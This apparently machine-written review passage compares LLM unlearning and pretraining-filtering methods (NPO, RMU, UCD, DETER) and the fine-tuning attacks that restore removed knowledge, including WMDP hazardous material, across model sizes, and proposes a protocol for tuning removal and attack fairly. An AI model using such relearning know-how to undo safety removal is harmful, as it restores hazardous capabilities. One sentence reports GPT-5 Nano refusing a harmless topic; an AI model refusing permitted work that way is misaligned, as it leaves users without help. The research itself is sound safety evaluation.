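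Memory is tight because training with an optimiser like Adam stores four numbers per parameter: the weight, its gradient and two running averages. At 32 bits each, 70 billion parameters would take about 1,120 GB, nearly all of the 1,128 GB on the eight processors, before counting activations. Storing the numbers at 16 bits halves this. NPO also needs the original model's probabilities, which can mean loading a second copy of the model.

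This memory limit biases comparisons between sizes. Gradient ascent on its own, the method that still fits in memory for the largest models, is also the one most likely to badly damage a model. Researchers can save memory with LoRA or a compressed optimiser, but this adds another difference between sizes. Chen and colleagues, for example, switched to an 8-bit version of AdamW for models of 7 billion parameters and above.

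UCD avoids training the large model. Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned one small model on the forget set and another on the retain set, then adjusted the large model's prediction for each next token:

adjusted log-probability = log P − α × (log A_forget − log A_retain)

P is the large model's probability for the token, A_forget and A_retain are the small models' probabilities, and α sets the strength. The small models had 13 billion parameters, and training them took two 48 GB processors. But all three models have to run whenever someone uses the system, which took four H200s instead of one.

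*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (Merchant and Levy, 2025) used the same idea, with two 4-billion-parameter models, to make Gemma-3-27B forget company mergers. By the paper's formula, generating each token takes 2(N + 2n) operations instead of 2N, where N and n are the parameter counts of the large and small models, which is about 30% more here. If the forget and retain sets are the same size and every model trains for one pass, the method uses more total computation than gradient ascent once the system has generated about seven tokens for every token in the forget set.

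Neither method can show how removal changes with size, because both leave the large model's weights unchanged. Anyone who has those weights can run the large model without the small ones and recover all the removed knowledge with no extra effort.

### A minimum tuning protocol

A fair comparison has to tune removal and attack at every size, with the same effort:

1. **Set one budget.** Give each size the same number of trial runs. If the best learning rate falls at the edge of the range tried, extend the range.
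2. **Tune the removal.** Vary the learning rate and the strength of the forget loss. For RMU, set the coefficient relative to the activation length, choose layers at the same relative depth, and vary the retain weight. Keep a gentle, a medium and a harsh version of each model.
3. **Match the models.** Compare versions that have lost the same share of their above-chance knowledge and of their general ability. On the TOFU forget set described above, extraction strength rose 11 times as much after RMU as after Chen and colleagues' own pruning method when each ran at its main setting. Between versions with equal remaining ability, it rose only two to three times as much.
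4. **Tune the attack.** For each model, try at least five learning rates with one optimiser, and keep the one that recovers the knowledge with the least data without ruining general ability. Attack a never-trained model of the same size in the same way.
5. **Check that the attack works.** At each size, include a lightly unlearned model that should be easy to restore. If the attack fails on that model too, its failure on the others says nothing about resistance.
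6. **Isolate forced changes.** If the largest model needs LoRA or a compressed optimiser, repeat one smaller size both with and without it.
7. **Run the untuned comparison too.** Apply the smallest model's best settings to every other size and report those results beside the tuned ones.

Tuning the attack's learning rate separately for each model size takes 20 attacks per size, or 80 for four sizes, if five learning rates are tried on three versions of the unlearned model and one never-trained model. If a trend with size appears with the smallest model's settings but disappears after tuning, the settings caused it. If the trend remains, size becomes a more likely explanation, provided that the models also share their training data and recipe.

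## What else differs when sizes or generations are compared

Researchers who pretrain their own models can keep the data and training recipe the same at every size, but few can afford to train models larger than a billion or two parameters. To test larger models, the rest have to use ones that developers release, which differ in much more than size.

### Families made up of different releases

Several unlearning studies compare Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these models to unlearn TOFU's fictional authors. Its two smaller models come from Meta's Llama 3.2 release and the largest from Llama 3.1. The names used in a paper can obscure such differences in release. Tang and Khanna call two of their models Llama-3-3B and Llama-3-8B, although the 3-billion-parameter Llama is a 3.2 model.

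Meta reportedly made the two small models by pruning a larger one, which means deleting part of its weights, and then training what remained to imitate larger models. If so, a small Llama may contain more knowledge than a model of its size trained from scratch, and it may relearn faster, since Lee and colleagues found that inherited weights can speed up relearning. Comparing small and large Llamas would then understate the effect of size.

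Pruning can't change how often the models trained on facts about TOFU's fictitious authors, because researchers teach those facts by fine-tuning, but it could still change how fast the models learn and forget. Yang and colleagues also use Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all from one release. A trend that appeared in both families would be harder to attribute to the mixture.

A model's family or training recipe could affect its recall as much as a tenfold increase in size. When Smith and colleagues asked models for scholarly references, the recall score rose by 0.22 to 0.24 for every tenfold increase in parameters within the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. But Llama models scored above the overall trend and Gemma and Qwen models below it, and models of equal size differed by up to 0.23.

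The trend for a single model family can combine several training recipes. The Llama trend includes releases 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, as well as a fine-tuned version of the 405-billion-parameter model. Its scores measure recall before any removal, which affects recovery because a model that knew more to begin with usually has a higher score to return to.

### Small models with little to remove

A test can detect removal only if the model passed it beforehand. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford found that even models of 1.8 billion parameters did badly on medical exams when trained on ordinary web text. Rathi and Radford switched to a selection of educational pages, but the smaller models were still too weak for the exams.

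The number of questions limits what an exam can show. One of the exams has 1,273 four-choice questions, so a model that guesses at random scores between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of attempts. An unfiltered model that scores 27% can't be distinguished from one that guesses at random, so a filter can't visibly lower its score.

Glarou and Jaggi avoid this problem by measuring the loss on the text of the correct answer, which can improve long before a model gets any question right. They average the loss over four checkpoints from the last tenth of pretraining, because it varies from one checkpoint to the next. But we can't tell from a lower loss whether the model could answer a user's question.

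Models that score near the minimum can also distort a trend. Smith and colleagues could verify only 22 of the 215 references that Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters produced. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and the surname "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. It scored 0.054, and from there the Qwen family's scores, which come from only three models, rose by 0.366 per tenfold increase in size. Smith and colleagues attribute part of this steep rise to the scores starting near the minimum.

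In a study of removal, the same problem could make larger models look more resistant. A small model that knew almost nothing before removal needs almost no fine-tuning to return to its original score, while a larger one has more knowledge to regain. The data needed for recovery would then rise with size among the smallest models, even if larger models were no more resistant.

### Tests that mean different things for different models

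A four-choice exam can make a model seem to know more than it does. O'Brien and colleagues showed this by always choosing the longest answer on the WMDP biology questions. Fine-tuning on similar questions could teach a model this shortcut, which would look like the return of removed knowledge. If larger models learn the shortcut more readily, they would seem to recover more of that knowledge.

Comparisons between generations are complicated by the fact that later models may have trained on copies of WMDP and TOFU, which have both been public since 2024. Such a model could have memorised the answers to WMDP questions separately from the biology papers that researchers use as a forget set, and its score might survive unlearning better for that reason alone. TOFU's questions are about fictional authors, and the benchmark depends on models not having trained on them. Researchers can check this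 by asking each model about the authors before fine-tuning it.

A refusal can also be mistaken for missing knowledge. When Smith and colleagues asked GPT-5 Nano for references on biometric voter registration, it declined, although the topic is harmless. If one generation refuses more often than another, a test that counts refusals as wrong answers will make that generation look as if it has lost the knowledge.

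Tokens may not be comparable between models. Glarou and Jaggi average loss over tokens, which works because all their models divide text into tokens in the same way. Other researchers average over bytes to reduce the effect of different tokenisers. Counts of the tokens needed for recovery have the same problem, because a million tokens is more text for a model whose tokens are longer.

### Comparisons between generations

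It is unclear whether anyone has applied one removal method to successive generations of a model family and measured how quickly the knowledge returned. Combining results from separate experiments is a poor substitute, because researchers tend to pair each benchmark with particular models. Tang and Khanna remove knowledge of TOFU's fictitious authors from Llama 3 models, books and news from Llama 2, and WMDP's hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B. Yang and colleagues use nearly the same pairings. Any difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3 in these results could therefore come from the benchmarks as well as the models.

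Even the size of a newer model can be ambiguous, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Smith and colleagues found that recall in these models followed the overall trend reasonably well when they counted all the parameters, although the models did worse than dense ones with the same total. For an attacker, the number of active parameters largely determines the arithmetic per token, and the total determines the memory needed. Smith and colleagues also warn that model size and training data quality change together from one generation to the next, so their results can't separate the two.

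The closest thing to a controlled change of generation is a change of optimiser. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained most of their models with Muon, which evens out the strength of each update across the directions of a weight matrix, and some with the more common AdamW. The data and architecture stayed the same, and the attacker used the same optimiser as the developer, because a mismatch slows the attack. The table shows how many million PubMed tokens the attacker needed to match the unfiltered baseline's loss.

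| Parameters | Method | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 113 million | Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 113 million | DETER | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 224 million | Document filtering | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 224 million | Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 224 million | DETER | 0.47 | 0.64 |

Undoing document filtering took about twice as many tokens with AdamW as with Muon at 113 million parameters, and 1.6 times as many at 224 million. Making the Muon models nine times larger reduced the tokens needed by only about a quarter, to 0.10 million. If a developer's old generation were the 113-million-parameter AdamW model and its new one the billion-parameter Muon model, recovery would take 2.7 times fewer tokens, and most of that drop would come from the optimiser.

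The optimiser also affects the size trend. As models grew from 113 to 224 million parameters, the number of tokens needed to undo filtering fell by about 30% with AdamW but only about 8% with Muon. The AdamW figures come from one fine-tuning seed. The DETER runs also used weaker suppression with AdamW, so only the filtering and RMU rows give a fairly clean comparison.

When in pretraining a developer starts to remove a subject also matters. Rathi and Radford varied when loss masking began in models of up to 521 million parameters. Starting 40% of the way through made masking about ten times less effective, as measured by the compute slowdown. With DETER, by contrast, later suppression was usually harder to undo. Two generations that nominally use the same method could therefore differ greatly because the developer started at a different point.

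### Differences between runs of the same model

Two models with the same size, data and training recipe can relearn at different speeds because their random starting weights differ. In Marosi and Antal's experiment on country capitals, the two 7-billion-parameter runs differed by about 0.3 logits in their knowledge of the capitals. From the last checkpoint, one run needed 30 million tokens to relearn them and the other 18 million, a ratio of 1.7. In their smaller models, a tenfold increase in size reduced the training needed by a factor of 1.9. Different starting weights can therefore matter nearly as much as a tenfold change in size.

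A rough calculation shows how many runs it would take to tell them apart. Estimated from these two runs, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the token count is

ln(30/18) ÷ √2 ≈ 0.36

and the effect of a tenfold increase in size is ln(1.9) ≈ 0.64. With n runs at each of two sizes, the standard error of the difference is 0.36 × √(2/n). That is 0.51 with one run per size, so an effect of 0.64 could easily be chance. With three runs it is 0.29, and the effect is just over twice the standard error. An estimate of spread from two runs is very uncertain, but it suggests that a single pretraining run per size, as in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, can reveal only large effects. DETER's fivefold rise is probably large enough, and the small decline for filtering is not.

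Results also vary between unlearning runs. Yang and colleagues unlearned TOFU's fictional authors from Llama-3.2-1B with different seeds and learning rates. The training loss moved steadily in one direction, while the balance between forgetting and retained ability first improved and then got worse. The training loss alone can't show when to stop, so each run ends at a somewhat arbitrary point. Averaging the weights of different runs often gave a better model than any single run. If the best stopping point changes with model size, testing one run per size could show a trend caused only by when each run ended.

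Measuring this variation takes little compute. One NPO run took 20 minutes on the 1-billion-parameter Llama and 31 minutes on the 3-billion-parameter one, so researchers could repeat it with ten seeds in a few hours, but most of them could not pretrain a 7-billion-parameter model ten times.

### Two studies of token filtering that disagree

Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi, both trained models with nearly the same architecture on the same educational web pages, filtered out the same subject, and then tried to restore the removed knowledge with the same collection of papers. Undoing token removal took about nine times as many tokens as undoing document filtering in Rathi and Radford's largest model, but only 2.2 times as many in Glarou and Jaggi's. The table lists how the two studies differed. The F1 score combines the share of flagged documents that are medical with the share of medical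 documents that the classifier flags, and a perfect score is 1.

| | Rathi and Radford | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 1.8 billion parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
| Optimiser | AdamW | Muon |
| Document classifier's F1 score | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Text removed by document filtering | 18% of documents | Documents with 20% of tokens |
| Tokens hidden by token removal | The share that gave the best F1 score | 15%, or 20% in the largest model |
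| Active features needed to label a token medical | 2 | 3 |
| Text used to measure medical loss | PubMed without its non-medical tokens | Ordinary PubMed text |
| Model that RMU changed | Apparently the unfiltered model | The filtered model |
| RMU settings | The same at every size | Tuned for each size |

Several of these differences can't account for much of the gap. As Glarou and Jaggi's models grew ninefold in size, the advantage of token removal over document filtering rose from 1.26 times to 2.16 times. Extending that trend to 1.8 billion parameters gives about 2.5 times. Rounding to whole fine-tuning steps can't explain much of it either. Their largest model needed about 2.5 steps to undo document filtering and 5.6 to undo token removal, and an error of half a step in each would put the ratio between 1.7 and 3.1.

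The optimiser also seems an unlikely cause. AdamW increased the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering, so the ratio would rise only if AdamW increased the number for token removal by a larger factor. For RMU and DETER, the increase was about the same as for document filtering or smaller.

Document filtering removed a similar amount of text in both studies, although the two teams seem to have defined medical text differently. Rathi and Radford's classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, while Glarou and Jaggi's figures imply about 9%, because the top 5% of their corpus was 94% medical and contained 51% of all medical documents. The F1 scores are also hard to compare, since F1 depends on how common medical documents are in the test set.

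The evaluation text is a more likely explanation. Rathi and Radford removed the non-medical tokens from the PubMed text on which they measured loss, but Glarou and Jaggi don't describe doing this. On unfiltered papers, a model can make up for poor prediction of medical terms by learning the standard phrasing. When Glarou and Jaggi's token-filtered model with 521 million parameters matched the baseline on PubMed, its excess loss on medical exam answers had fallen only from 2.64 to 2.34. If Rathi and Radford measured recovery on medical tokens alone, their token-filtered models would have had to learn much more medicine to reach the target.

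The token classifier could also matter. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels and found that a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, while further errors did less and less additional harm. Glarou and Jaggi built their own version of the classifier, and if it made slightly more mistakes, token removal could have lost much of its advantage. But they hid a larger share of tokens than the share that gave the best F1 score, which should have made the filter stronger.

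In both studies, some form of token filtering was about twice as hard to undo as document filtering. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, loss masking, which leaves the medical tokens visible to the model, took twice as many tokens to undo as document filtering, close to the 2.2 times that Glarou and Jaggi found for token removal. Their disagreement is about how much hiding the medical tokens from the model adds to that difficulty.

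The studies also reach different conclusions about whether RMU works better than document filtering, probably because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that was already filtered. Their RMU figure therefore measures what unlearning adds to filtering, so it can't be used to compare the two as alternatives.
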